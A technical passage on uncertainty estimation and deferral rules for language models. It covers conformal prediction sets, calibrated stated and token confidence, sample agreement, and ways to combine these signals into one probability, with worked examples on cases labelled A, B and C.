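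Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee 90% for each individual case when inputs never repeat exactly. Any method with such a guarantee must include each possible answer, even an absurd one, at least 90% of the time, because a finite calibration set can't rule out that a particular input is a rare exception whose right answer is unlike those of similar inputs. A method that ignored the data, returning all the answers 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, would do equally well.

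Conformal prediction can give guarantees for groups of cases if the engineer fixes the groups in advance and calibrates a separate cut-off for each one. Rescaling a confidence score by group also requires fixing the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. Mehrtens and colleagues note that enough labelled cases may be hard to find for rare diseases. The cases with one-answer sets can't simply be treated as one of these groups, because the cut-off determines which cases get a one-answer set.

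Even the average guarantee no longer holds if new cases come from a different source than the calibration data. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, 2023) calibrated sets on high school computer science questions and used them on business ethics questions, where coverage was about 83% instead of the intended 90%. Mehrtens and colleagues found that coverage also fell short on tissue images from new clinics, and when they changed only the proportions of the diagnoses. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

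### How often one-answer sets are wrong

Suppose a system builds prediction sets for 1,000 questions with exactly 90% coverage, so 100 sets miss the right answer. The system answers the 500 questions whose sets contain one answer and defers the rest. All 100 misses could fall among those 500. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but the system would be wrong on 20% of the questions it answers. If a deferral counts as 0.2 of an error, this system does no better than one that defers everything.

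The misses might instead all fall among the larger sets, in which case the system makes no mistakes. The guarantee allows any error rate between these extremes. If there were only 100 one-answer sets, all of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

For tasks with two possible answers, one can calculate the error exactly. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, start from the observation that a two-answer set can't miss and an empty set always misses. The remaining misses must be one-answer sets, so

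error of one-answer sets = (α − rate of empty sets) / rate of one-answer sets

In a yes-or-no task with no empty sets, the 20% in the example is therefore the actual error rate as well as the worst case. If 20 of the 1,000 sets were empty, the error rate would be (0.10 − 0.02)/0.50, or 16%. With more than two possible answers, larger sets can also miss the correct answer, so the same reasoning gives only an upper limit.

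The formula is exact if the overall miss rate is exactly α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove this for a version of conformal prediction that breaks ties at random and learns the right answer after every case. With a fixed calibration set, the long-run miss rate varies around α and the formula needs an adjustment, which they say earlier papers had left out. It's still a useful estimate, and it requires only counts of the empty and one-answer sets, not labels for the new cases. The estimate is noisy when α is large, because many sets are then empty and few contain exactly one answer.

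A stricter target may not solve the problem, because it also tends to reduce the number of one-answer sets. If cutting α from 10% to 5% lowered the share of one-answer sets from 50% to 30%, then in a yes-or-no task without empty sets, the error rate among them would fall only from 20% to about 17%. The engineer also can't reach every answer rate by adjusting α. In one test on chemical data, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues never got one-answer sets for more than about 40% of cases, whatever α they chose.

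Mehrtens and colleagues found several papers that raised a classifier's accuracy by keeping only its one-answer sets. They call this an incorrect use of conformal prediction because it gives no control over the accuracy of those sets. They describe two ways of reaching 90% coverage in a yes-or-no task. In the first, 80% of cases get a correct one-answer set, 10% get a wrong one, and 10% get a set with both answers, so 11% of the one-answer sets are wrong. In the second, 90% of cases get both answers and 10% get a wrong one-answer set, so every one-answer set is wrong.

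### Why smaller sets are usually more accurate

Real classifiers tend to do much better than the second arrangement, though it is possible. Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, a language model from 2023, on four-option questions in 16 subjects, with a coverage target of 90%. In every subject, the model's top answer was less accurate when the set was larger. One-answer sets were right close to 90% of the time in most subjects, far more often than the model's top answers overall. At a deferral cost of 0.2, a system that answered only the questions with one-answer sets would have done well.

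Mehrtens and colleagues found the same tendency on their skin images, where one-answer sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the target rate. But they attribute this to the neural network rather than the conformal procedure, because the network's confidence was higher on images it classified correctly.

This explanation is convincing, because the coverage guarantee holds even when the score is useless. If we give each option of a four-option question a random score and set the cut-off so that each option has a 90% chance of being included, coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. About one set in 280 contains a single answer, and those answers are right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The guarantee would hold even if the score were systematically worse for right answers, so the link between small sets and accuracy depends entirely on whether the score tends to be better for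 right answers than for wrong ones.

With the common score of 1 minus the model's probability, a one-answer set means that only the top answer's probability is above a threshold. Set size is therefore a coarse summary of probabilities already available. Kumar and colleagues recommend using set size to filter out poor predictions, while Mehrtens and colleagues would put a threshold directly on the model's confidence and use labelled data to guarantee the error rate of the accepted answers. The second approach seems better for deciding whether to answer or defer, because it controls the relevant error and allows finer adjustments.

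Size is an especially crude signal when there are few possible answers. A yes-or-no task has only four possible sets, including the empty one. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into "benign" and "malignant", most sets at high coverage targets contained both labels and so gave a doctor no information. When there are more possible answers, a set may still help a person who takes over the case. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) considers this use.

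Set size is also an unreliable way to compare models. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine families of language models on five tasks, with six options per question, and found that a more accurate model could have larger sets. Larger models sometimes had larger sets than smaller ones, and tuning models to follow instructions tended to increase set size. A system that chooses between two models therefore shouldn't favour the one with the smaller set without checking how size relates to accuracy for each.

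### In what sense size measures uncertainty

Average set size does have a mathematical link to entropy. The entropy in question is that of the right answer given the input, written H(Y|X), which measures how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the true probabilities. Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, prove several upper bounds on it. The simplest, for K possible answers and a large calibration set, is approximately

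H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[ln(K − size) | miss] + (1 − α) · E[ln(size) | no miss]

where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). One can read the bound as a way of finding the right answer in two steps. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the set contains the answer. The other two are the uncertainty about which candidate it is, outside the set or inside it.

For four-option questions with α = 0.1, the average entropy can't exceed about 0.43 nats if every set has one answer, or about 1.02 nats if every set has two. The maximum, when all four options are equally likely, is 1.39 nats. Small sets with good coverage therefore show that the right answers are fairly predictable on average.

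The bound works in only one direction. Large sets don't show that the answers are unpredictable, because a bad model produces large sets even for easy questions. With the random scores above, the average set contains 3.6 of the 4 options, whatever the questions are.

The bound is also of little use for factual questions. If every question has exactly one right answer, H(Y|X) is zero, so the upper bound holds whatever the set size. The size then reflects what the model doesn't know, which the bound doesn't account for. H(Y|X) differs from semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's own answers vary.

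Even when inputs are ambiguous, the size of a prediction set may be a poor guide to individual cases. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) cites work by Hagos and Lundström, who found very weak to weak correlations between set sizes and human annotations on several datasets with overlapping classes.

A more recent paper, *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026), gives both upper and lower limits, but for changes in average set size. It assigns each set a loss of 1 for every answer it contains, plus 1/λ if it misses the right one. Leaving out an answer with probability p adds p/λ to the expected loss and including it adds 1, so the best set contains exactly the answers with probability λ or more. A conformal set would take this form if the model's probabilities were the true ones. The paper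 measures uncertainty by the lowest achievable expected loss, and the value of new information by how much it reduces that loss.

When a question has two equally likely answers and someone reveals the right one, the best set shrinks from two answers to one for any λ up to 0.5, a gain of 1. For higher λ, the best set is empty before the reveal, and the gain is 1/λ − 1. Averaged over all λ from 0 to 1, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is exactly the entropy that revealing the answer removes. Zhang and Bates prove that the average over λ always equals the standard (Shannon) measure of information.

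They then show that when a model gets extra information, its average set size falls by an amount between two of these gains, taken at the values of λ given by the calibrated cut-offs. The bounds include some slack for errors in the model and for the finite calibration set. The drop in average set size is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a new source of information helps. The result doesn't establish whether a one-answer set on one question is more trustworthy than a two-answer set on another, and a deferral rule requires that comparison.

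The choice of α also affects which information reduces set size most. In a synthetic example, Zhang and Bates constructed two features with nearly the same Shannon information. One reduced set size more when the coverage target was above about 60%, and the other did when the target was lower.

### How α and the score can reorder cases

The ranking of two individual cases can reverse in the same way. In Case A, ten samples split 6–3–1. Suppose they split 3–2–2–2–1 in Case C. Agreement is then 0.3, and semantic entropy is 1.56 nats, compared with 0.90 for Case A. The table shows each case's set size at different cut-offs. A lower α means a higher cut-off.

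| Score | Cut-off | Case A (6–3–1) | Case C (3–2–2–2–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − share of samples | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − share of samples | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 − share of samples | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Cumulative share | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, which has the same effect here as the 0.75 used earlier, Case C gets a one-answer set and Case A doesn't. A system that answers whenever the set has one member would defer Case A and answer Case C with a response that appeared in three of ten samples. At a cut-off of 0.8, the order reverses. Agreement and entropy both rank Case A as more certain throughout, so set size can rank cases differently even though all three measures come from the same samples.

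Case C's set goes from empty to one answer to four as the cut-off rises. An empty set is the smallest possible, but it usually means no candidate looks good. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of an unfamiliar case and a two-answer set as a sign of an ambiguous one. A rule that always treated smaller sets as safer would badly misjudge cases with empty sets.

The last row of the table uses a different score, called adaptive prediction sets. An answer's score is the combined share of all answers at least as common as it is. In Case A the scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. In Case C they are 0.3 for the most common answer, 0.9 for each of the three tied ones, and 1 for the last. Because this score adds up shares, a case with scattered samples needs a large set. Ye and colleagues note that the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average but may cover hard cases too rarely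 and easy ones too often. The adaptive score addresses this but gives larger sets on average.

One can even choose a score to get more one-answer sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2026) introduces a score that increased their number by over 20% in some tests on images and multiple-choice questions, with little effect on average set size and the same coverage guarantee. Because the model itself is unchanged, some of the extra one-answer sets presumably come from cases where a second answer was plausible, so anyone who adopts such a score to answer more often should remeasure the error rate of the one-answer sets.

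Conformal confidence, the coverage level at which a one-answer set gains a second member, is an alternative to counting answers. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* points out that it is continuous, whereas set size has only a few levels, so it can detect smaller differences. However, it doesn't remove the problem with Case C. With the simple score, it depends on the cut-off at which the runner-up enters the set, which is 0.7 in Case A and 0.8 in Case C, so Case C again looks more certain. One would also need the level at which the first answer enters, where Case A has the advantage.

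### Sets for free-text answers

For multiple-choice questions, the system can score every option, including ones the model never gave. It can't list every possible free-text answer, so it builds the set from samples. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model answers each calibration question several times, and the system groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Each group gets a reliability score, such as its share of the samples, and the question's calibration score is 1 minus the reliability of the most reliable correct group. For a new question, the set contains the groups of sampled answers that meet the cut-off.

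Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable answer in a share 1 − α of cases. A question with several good answers can therefore have a large set in which every answer is right. The set can also be too large because the method puts two phrasings of one answer in different groups and counts them as two answers. A rule that defers on two-answer sets will then defer unnecessarily. A person or program has to judge which calibration answers are acceptable, so the guarantee covers answers that this judge would accept, even wrongly.

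The larger difficulty is that for some questions the model samples no right answer. Wang, Kuang and colleagues give such calibration questions an infinite score, because no cut-off could bring the right answer into the set. This limits how small α can usefully be. If the samples contain no right answer for 150 of 1,000 calibration questions, the lowest workable α is about 15%. An engineer who asks for 90% coverage gets an infinite cut-off, so each set contains everything the model sampled but will still miss the right answer on about 15% of questions.

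Dropping those 150 questions from the calibration set and using the remaining 850 gives a finite cut-off and smaller sets, but the 90% guarantee then applies only to questions on which the model samples a right answer. If such questions remain 85% of the total, coverage over all questions is about 0.85 × 0.9, or 77%. Wang, Kuang and colleagues keep the failed questions for this reason, and warn that removing them can be especially harmful when the new questions come from a different domain.

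Changing the score doesn't lower this limit, because it only changes how the system ranks answers it already has. Wang, Kuang and colleagues propose a score that gives equal weight to an answer's share of the samples and to a measure of how much the question influences the model's predictions at each layer of the network. They report a better trade-off between coverage and set size than with scores based on the output alone, most clearly when calibration and test questions came from different subjects.

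Drawing more samples lowers the chance that all of them miss the right answer, provided the model sometimes gives it. If the model is right 10% of the time, ten samples will all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and fifty will all miss with probability of about 0.5%. If the model repeats the same wrong answer every time, further samples add nothing. In Case B, all ten samples agree, so the set contains only that answer at every cut-off. If that answer is wrong, no choice of α will add the right one.

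## The case for relying on a single calibrated signal

The case for using only one signal is that Chow's rule needs only one probability, and a signal rescaled on labelled cases already estimates it. More signals can help only by improving that estimate, and they may improve it much less than you would expect from their number.

### Three signals from the same ten samples

In Case A, the three signals that favour deferral all come from the same ten samples, so they aren't independent evidence. Ten samples can divide among answers in only 42 ways, from ten identical answers to ten different ones. The division determines both agreement and the discrete version of semantic entropy. It also determines the size of the set, if the set's score depends only on each answer's share of the samples and its cut-off is fixed.

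An unrepresentative batch of answers therefore distorts all three signals at once. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. In about 7% of batches of ten, the common answer appears seven times or fewer, and all three signals then indicate deferral under the thresholds used for Case A. If each signal were computed from its own ten samples, all three would indicate deferral together in about one case in 2,900 instead of one in 14.

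The three summaries differ, so the engineer's choice of which one to keep still matters. If the system gives the most common answer and all errors are equally bad, the result by Hofman and colleagues supports keeping agreement. The argument doesn't cover stated or token confidence, which the system can get without the ten samples.

Each extra signal also adds another threshold to set, and a more flexible rule needs more data to test. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% sure that a rule's error rate is at most 10%, and tries 101 thresholds for one signal. A standard precaution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of wrongly approving a threshold equally among the candidates. A threshold then passes if the rule answers 73 labelled cases without an error. With four signals and 101 thresholds for each, there are about 104 million combinations, and the requirement rises to 204 cases. More sophisticated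 tests can reduce this difference. But if the engineer skips the correction and keeps the combination that did best, that combination may well have been lucky on the labelled cases.

### Which single signal ranks best

Rabanser stresses that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors, so this approach needs a signal that ranks answers well. Tao and colleagues compared methods across 80 models and found that scoring the hedging words in an answer did best on average, roughly 10% ahead of the next-best method on both AUROC and calibration error. Results differed greatly between models, however. For the Qwen3 family, they also drew ten more samples and measured the share that matched the delivered answer. The table gives AUROCs for some of the models they tested.

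| Model | Stated number | Token confidence | Hedging words | Agreement with ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning mode | 0.733 | 0.791 | 0.726 | not measured |
| Grok 3 beta | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 | not measured |

Each of the four signals ranks first for at least one model. Agreement is far ahead on Qwen3 32B, where it was also the best calibrated. Hedging words rank first on the smallest model partly because of that model's failures to follow instructions. Tao and colleagues dropped replies in the wrong format, 17% of them on average, but a deployed system would have to answer or defer on those questions too.

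Hobelsberger and colleagues kept the model fixed, a Llama with three billion parameters, and varied the task. Their token confidence was the rescaled probability of the whole answer. The AUROCs were:

| Task | Token confidence, one run | Stated confidence, one run | Stated confidence, five runs | Sample agreement, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.673 | 0.646 | 0.636 | not reported |
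| Reading comprehension | 0.836 | 0.573 | 0.746 | 0.758 |
| Trivia | 0.841 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.793 |
| School maths | 0.838 | 0.548 | 0.736 | not reported |

Here token confidence did better in every comparison, although it takes only one run. On school maths it also beat CoCoA, a hybrid of token confidence and agreement that takes ten extra samples (0.838 against 0.786). CoCoA tied on trivia and led by about 0.01 on the other two tasks, a gap that could be due to chance in tests of 310 to 500 questions. Three different methods had the lowest calibration error, depending on the task, but this matters less to someone who plans to rescale the signal anyway.

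Token confidence isn't always the best signal, though. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested it on versions of Qwen2.5 7B that they had trained to reason, averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.72, better than the 0.66 of a second full-size model trained to predict errors. On maths, its AUROC was 0.52, barely above guessing, while the second model reached 0.78.

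This is likely because a reasoning model usually settles on an answer while it is still reasoning, so it gives the final answer high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Tao and colleagues computed token confidence over the whole response, which may be why the measure did well for their reasoning models.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Stated confidence would be the most convenient single signal, since it takes one run and users can read it directly. Without special training it is often poor, but several groups have now trained models to do better. The method of Damani and colleagues, called RLCR, rewards the model for both its answer and its stated confidence q:

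reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Other penalties can spoil this. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most about −0.19, but the model could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

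On the questions about several paragraphs, RLCR produced a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary training. On maths, RLCR's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, again with almost no change in accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar improvement, with calibration error falling from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rising slightly.

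Better calibration does not always improve ranking. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with three different calibration rewards. Calibration error fell from about 25% to between 8% and 14%, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

They trace the problem to how the model behaves before training. The three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and mostly gave high values even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the values a model produces, so there are few low-confidence responses to reward.

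Their remedy is to train the model on examples in an earlier stage. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.15, so the average target is still 0.30. The training set then includes equal numbers of responses at each target value, so the model trains on the whole range.

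Adding this stage before RLCR raised average AUROC across eight maths benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.86 and reduced calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09. The share of questions the model could answer with a certified error rate of at most 10% rose from 31% to 63%, compared with the 82% that a perfect ranking would have allowed.

When Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled at least four answers to each question, took the majority answer and averaged the stated confidences behind it, AUROC rose only from 0.863 to 0.876. This is good evidence that a signal that takes little compute can nearly match one that takes much more. The extra runs improved the answers more, raising accuracy from 67% to 72%.

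Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, would drop the written number. Models trained to state confidence tend to use very few values, which leaves few places to put a threshold. Fan and colleagues reserve two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and define

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

The signal varies continuously, so it can be trained directly against the outcome. In maths it gave 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. When the model answered 80% of questions, 96.2% of its answers were right, compared with 91.0% for RLCR. The method also improved overall accuracy, which accounts for part of that lead.

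Fan and colleagues achieved a smaller gain without retraining. They replaced RLCR's written number with an average over the probabilities of the possible digits, which raised its AUROC in maths from 0.831 to 0.852. Both approaches lose one of the main advantages of stated confidence, which is that it doesn't require access to token probabilities.

### Settling Cases A and B

To apply this approach to the two running examples, suppose an engineer calibrates two candidate signals, agreement and stated confidence, on 1,000 labelled questions from the same task. Answers with agreement of 0.6 were right 52% of the time, and unanimous ones 95%. Answers with a stated confidence of about 95% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 55% were right 40%. At a deferral cost of 0.2, the engineer would now defer Case A using either signal, so that conflict was only a matter of scale. Case B still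 depends on the choice of signal, because the engineer would answer it using agreement but defer it using stated confidence.

The engineer chooses between the rules by comparing the total harm from each one's wrong answers and deferrals. For example, the agreement rule might answer 60% of the questions and get 8% of those wrong, while the stated-confidence rule might answer 35% and get 12% of those wrong.

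agreement: 0.60 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.128

stated confidence: 0.35 × 0.12 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.172

Agreement has a lower expected loss than stated confidence, by 0.044 per question, so the system uses agreement, defers Case A and answers Case B. If the nine extra runs needed to measure agreement cost more than 4.4% of the harm from a wrong answer, stated confidence is the better choice and the system defers both cases.

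Total loss at the chosen threshold is a better measure here than AUROC, which averages over all thresholds. In Fan and colleagues' coding tests, RLCR made the fewest errors at very low answer rates, while their own method made the fewest at higher rates.

Case B can be answered without considering its stated confidence of 55%, because the 95% accuracy of unanimous answers already includes the ones with low stated confidence, in the proportion in which they occur. Treating them separately would help only if they were right less than 80% of the time, which can be hard to establish. If 20 of the 1,000 labelled questions were like Case B and the model got 14 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would run from about 48% to 85%. That range includes 80%, so the engineer couldn't tell whether to defer them.

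### When the best signal changes

The main objection is that no signal is best for every model and task. Agreement was best for Qwen3 32B and token confidence for the small Llama, and the probability of the final answer went from useful to nearly useless when the task changed to maths. An engineer who picks a signal from a published ranking could easily pick one that works poorly for their own model or task.

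The engineer can repeat the comparison for each deployment, and again whenever the model changes, instead of relying on a published ranking. A few hundred labelled cases are enough to rule out a signal as weak as the one that scored 0.52 above. They often won't be enough to show which of two good signals is better, but then choosing the slightly worse one does little harm.

Relying on a single calibrated signal works for a stable task with a steady supply of labels, but less well when the questions change and nobody notices. After RLCR training on questions about several paragraphs, the model's calibration error was 0.03 on similar questions but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

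Fresh labels don't always make the signal usable either. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on eight benchmarks of general reasoning, setting new thresholds with labelled questions from those benchmarks. Without the extra training stage, none of the five methods they tried could answer any questions with a certified error rate of at most 20%. With it, the methods could answer between 17% and 23% of the questions, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%. An engineer would then have to look for a different signal, and might not find a good one.

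Many systems also receive several kinds of question. If the probability of the final answer works for factual questions but fails for maths, a general assistant has no single best signal. The engineer could choose a signal for each kind, but only if the system can tell the kinds apart and there are enough labelled examples of each.

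## The case for combining the signals into one probability

A general assistant that handles both factual questions and maths may have no single best signal. Its best score is the probability that its answer is right given all the signals. The combining approach estimates this probability from labelled cases and then applies Chow's rule to it. When signals conflict, the estimate depends on how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones.

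### Why the joint probability is the best score

Let S stand for everything the signals show about a case, such as a stated confidence of 95% together with a 6–3–1 split. The ideal score is

η(S) = P(answer is right | S)

A rule that uses only the signals must treat all cases with the same S alike. Chow's rule then applies with η(S) as the probability of a correct answer, so the system should answer when η(S) ≥ 1 − c, where c is the penalty for deferring.

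The same score gives the best trade-off between answer rate and selective risk. Suppose a rule answers 100 cases with η = 0.7 and defers 100 others with η = 0.9. Answering the second group instead of the first keeps the answer rate the same and removes 20 expected errors. If a rule answers the cases with the highest η, no swap can reduce its expected errors, so no other rule based on the same signals has a lower selective risk at the same answer rate.

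With unlimited data, an extra signal can't increase the loss. It divides the cases that share the same S into smaller groups, and the system can choose separately for each group or ignore the division. The loss falls only if some groups land on the other side of the threshold. Suppose a set of cases has η = 0.9 and deferring incurs a loss of 0.2. If a new signal splits the set into halves with η of 0.85 and 0.95, the system still answers both, so the loss doesn't change. If the signal instead separates a fifth of the cases with η = 0.58 from the rest at 0.98, deferring that fifth reduces the loss by 0.42 − 0.2 = 0.22 per deferred case, or 0.044 averaged over the whole set.

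So the gain can be small even when the extra signal is informative. In the earlier example, unanimous answers with low stated confidence made up 2% of the 1,000 labelled questions. If their true accuracy were 60%, deferring them would reduce the loss by 0.2 on each and lower the overall loss from 0.128 to 0.124.

With limited data, an extra signal can do harm because the engineer has to estimate η for smaller groups. Suppose 100 labelled answers have a true accuracy of 90%, and a worthless signal splits them into 20 groups of five. Each group has an 8% chance of containing three or fewer right answers. Its estimated accuracy would then be 60% or less, and the system would defer similar cases unnecessarily. Without the split, the chance of this mistake is below 1 in 1,000. If the true accuracy were 60%, the opposite mistake would be even more likely. A third of the groups would contain four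 or five right answers, and the system would answer similar cases when it should defer.

Four signals with five levels each have 625 possible combinations, so 1,000 labelled cases would provide fewer than two per combination on average. Practical methods avoid this shortage of data by making assumptions about how the signals combine.

### Case A as a calculation with odds

The simplest assumption is that the signals are independent once we know whether the answer is right. Bayes' theorem then says to start from the overall odds that an answer is right and multiply by one ratio per signal:

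new odds = old odds × P(signal | right) / P(signal | wrong)

Suppose 80% of the model's answers are right, so the starting odds are 4 to 1. Suppose also that a stated confidence of 95% is twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, and that a 6–3–1 split is four times as common among wrong answers. For Case A the odds become

4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2

or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. If deferring costs 0.2, the threshold is 80% and the system defers. The stated confidence does count in favour of answering, since the split alone would have given even odds, but it doesn't count for enough.

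The same calculation can be done with counts. Of 1,000 labelled questions, the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A 6–3–1 split appears in 5% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, or 40 of each. A stated confidence of 95% appears in 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the two signals are independent within each group, 24 of the 40 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones also have a stated confidence of 95%. Of the 36 answers with both signals, 24 are right, or 67%.

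An engineer could avoid the independence assumption by counting how many of the answers with both features were right, but that estimate would be less precise. If 24 of 36 were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 80%. The odds calculation uses all 1,000 questions to estimate each ratio, which narrows the interval to about 55% to 77%.

The narrower interval is useful only if the assumption holds. If just five of the 40 wrong answers with this split had a stated confidence of 95%, then 24 of 29 such answers (83%) would be right, and the system should answer. If 24 of the 40 had it, the probability would be 50%. In both cases, each signal would look exactly as informative as before when tested alone. Whether combining signals helps therefore depends on how they behave together. This also applies to combining stated confidence with agreement, or semantic entropy with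 a probe of the model's internal activations.

### Counting the same samples twice

Agreement and semantic entropy clearly violate the independence assumption. If an engineer finds that Case A's entropy of 0.90 nats is also four times as common among wrong answers, and treats it as further independent evidence, the odds fall from 2 to 1/2 and the probability from 67% to 33%. Adding the two-answer conformal set in the same way lowers the odds to 1/8, or a probability of 11%.

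The entropy adds no new evidence, because the split already determines it. Its likelihood ratio given the split is 1, so the correct odds stay at 2 to 1. The weight of each further signal depends on how much more common it is among right answers than among wrong ones, comparing only answers that already share the other signals.

At a deferral penalty of 0.2, the double count doesn't change the decision on Case A. At a penalty of 0.4, the threshold is 60%, so the system should answer at 67% but would defer at 33%.

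In Case B, double counting is more dangerous because it makes the system answer when it should defer. Suppose unanimous samples are twice as common among right answers, and a stated confidence of 55% is three times as common among wrong ones. The odds that the answer is right are 4 × 2 × 1/3, or about 2.7 to 1, which is 73%, so the system should defer. If the engineer counts zero entropy and the one-answer set as two more independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1, and the system answers with an apparent probability of 91%.

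### Why an average of good signals isn't calibrated

A weighted average is the most common alternative to multiplying odds. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert each signal to a confidence between 0 and 1, average them, and tune the weights on graded answers. The signals include measures of agreement, semantic entropy, token probabilities and verdicts from a language model acting as judge. In their question-answering tests, the tuned average typically beat the individual signals. The ranking of those signals varied considerably from one dataset to another, which is a good reason to tune the weights for each task.

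A weighted average can be compared fairly with its component signals only on questions that weren't used to tune its weights. On the tuning questions, the best weights can't do worse than any single signal, because the average could put all its weight on that signal.

An equally weighted average also counts the samples twice if it includes both agreement and entropy. Bouchard and Chauhan measure agreement as the share of the other samples that match the delivered answer, which gives 5/9, or 0.56, if that answer is one of the six in Case A. They rescale entropy to 1 − entropy / ln(number of samples), which gives 0.61. Averaging the stated 0.95 with agreement gives 0.75. Adding the rescaled entropy lowers this to 0.71, even though it is calculated from the same split. Tuning can correct this by reducing the weights on overlapping signals.

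Averaging the signals has a more basic problem, familiar from forecasting research, where people have long averaged experts' probabilities. Even if each signal is perfectly calibrated, their average isn't. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) attributes this result for yes-or-no events to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) and to Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), who showed that an average with positive weights isn't coherent, meaning it can't be the probability of the event given both forecasts. Hora (2004) proved a similar result for forecasts of continuous quantities.

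The reason takes only a few lines to show. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let a and b be two calibrated scores, and let m be their average. For any calibrated score s, the mean of s·Y equals the mean of s², because a share s of the answers with that score are right. If m were calibrated too, the mean of m·Y would have to equal the mean of m². But expanding both gives

E[m·Y] − E[m²] = ¼ · E[(a − b)²]

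The right-hand side is positive unless the two scores always coincide. A positive value means the average tends to be too cautious, with high averages too low and low averages too high. By this measure, the more the signals disagree, the worse calibrated their average is.

Suppose half of all answers are right, and each of two calibrated signals reads either 80% or 20%. Suppose also that the signals are independent once we know whether the answer is right.

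| Readings | Share of cases | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| one of each | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

Two independent reasons for confidence are stronger than one, but the average of two signals can never exceed the higher signal. If the penalty for deferring is 0.1, the threshold for answering is 90%. A system that used the average would defer on every question, including the third that it would answer correctly 94% of the time.

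The average already puts the cases in the correct order here, so rescaling it fixes the problem. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a method, proposed by Ranjan and Gneiting, that passes the weighted average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The curve has two shape parameters. When both equal 1, the average stays the same. When they are equal and larger than 1, the average moves away from 0.5, toward 0 or 1. With both at 3, the example's 80% becomes 94.2%, almost exactly the true figure. The engineer fits the weights and the shape together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the labelled results most probable. The method also works when the original signals are uncalibrated.

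That last point matters for language models, whose signals are often far too high. Averaging overconfident signals can improve calibration by pulling extreme values inwards, but it may not pull them far enough. In Wang and colleagues' results for questions with one right answer, a plain average of stated confidence and agreement would be 73%, while the model was right 48% of the time. An engineer therefore needs to rescale the combined signal, even after rescaling each signal separately.

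### What CoCoA gains by multiplying

CoCoA, the hybrid that did no better than token confidence on trivia and worse on school maths in the earlier comparison, multiplies two uncertainties instead of averaging confidences. The name stands for "confidence and consistency-based approaches". For a delivered answer y and M further samples, Vashurin and colleagues define

uncertainty = u(y) · (1/M) · Σ [1 − similarity(y, sample i)]

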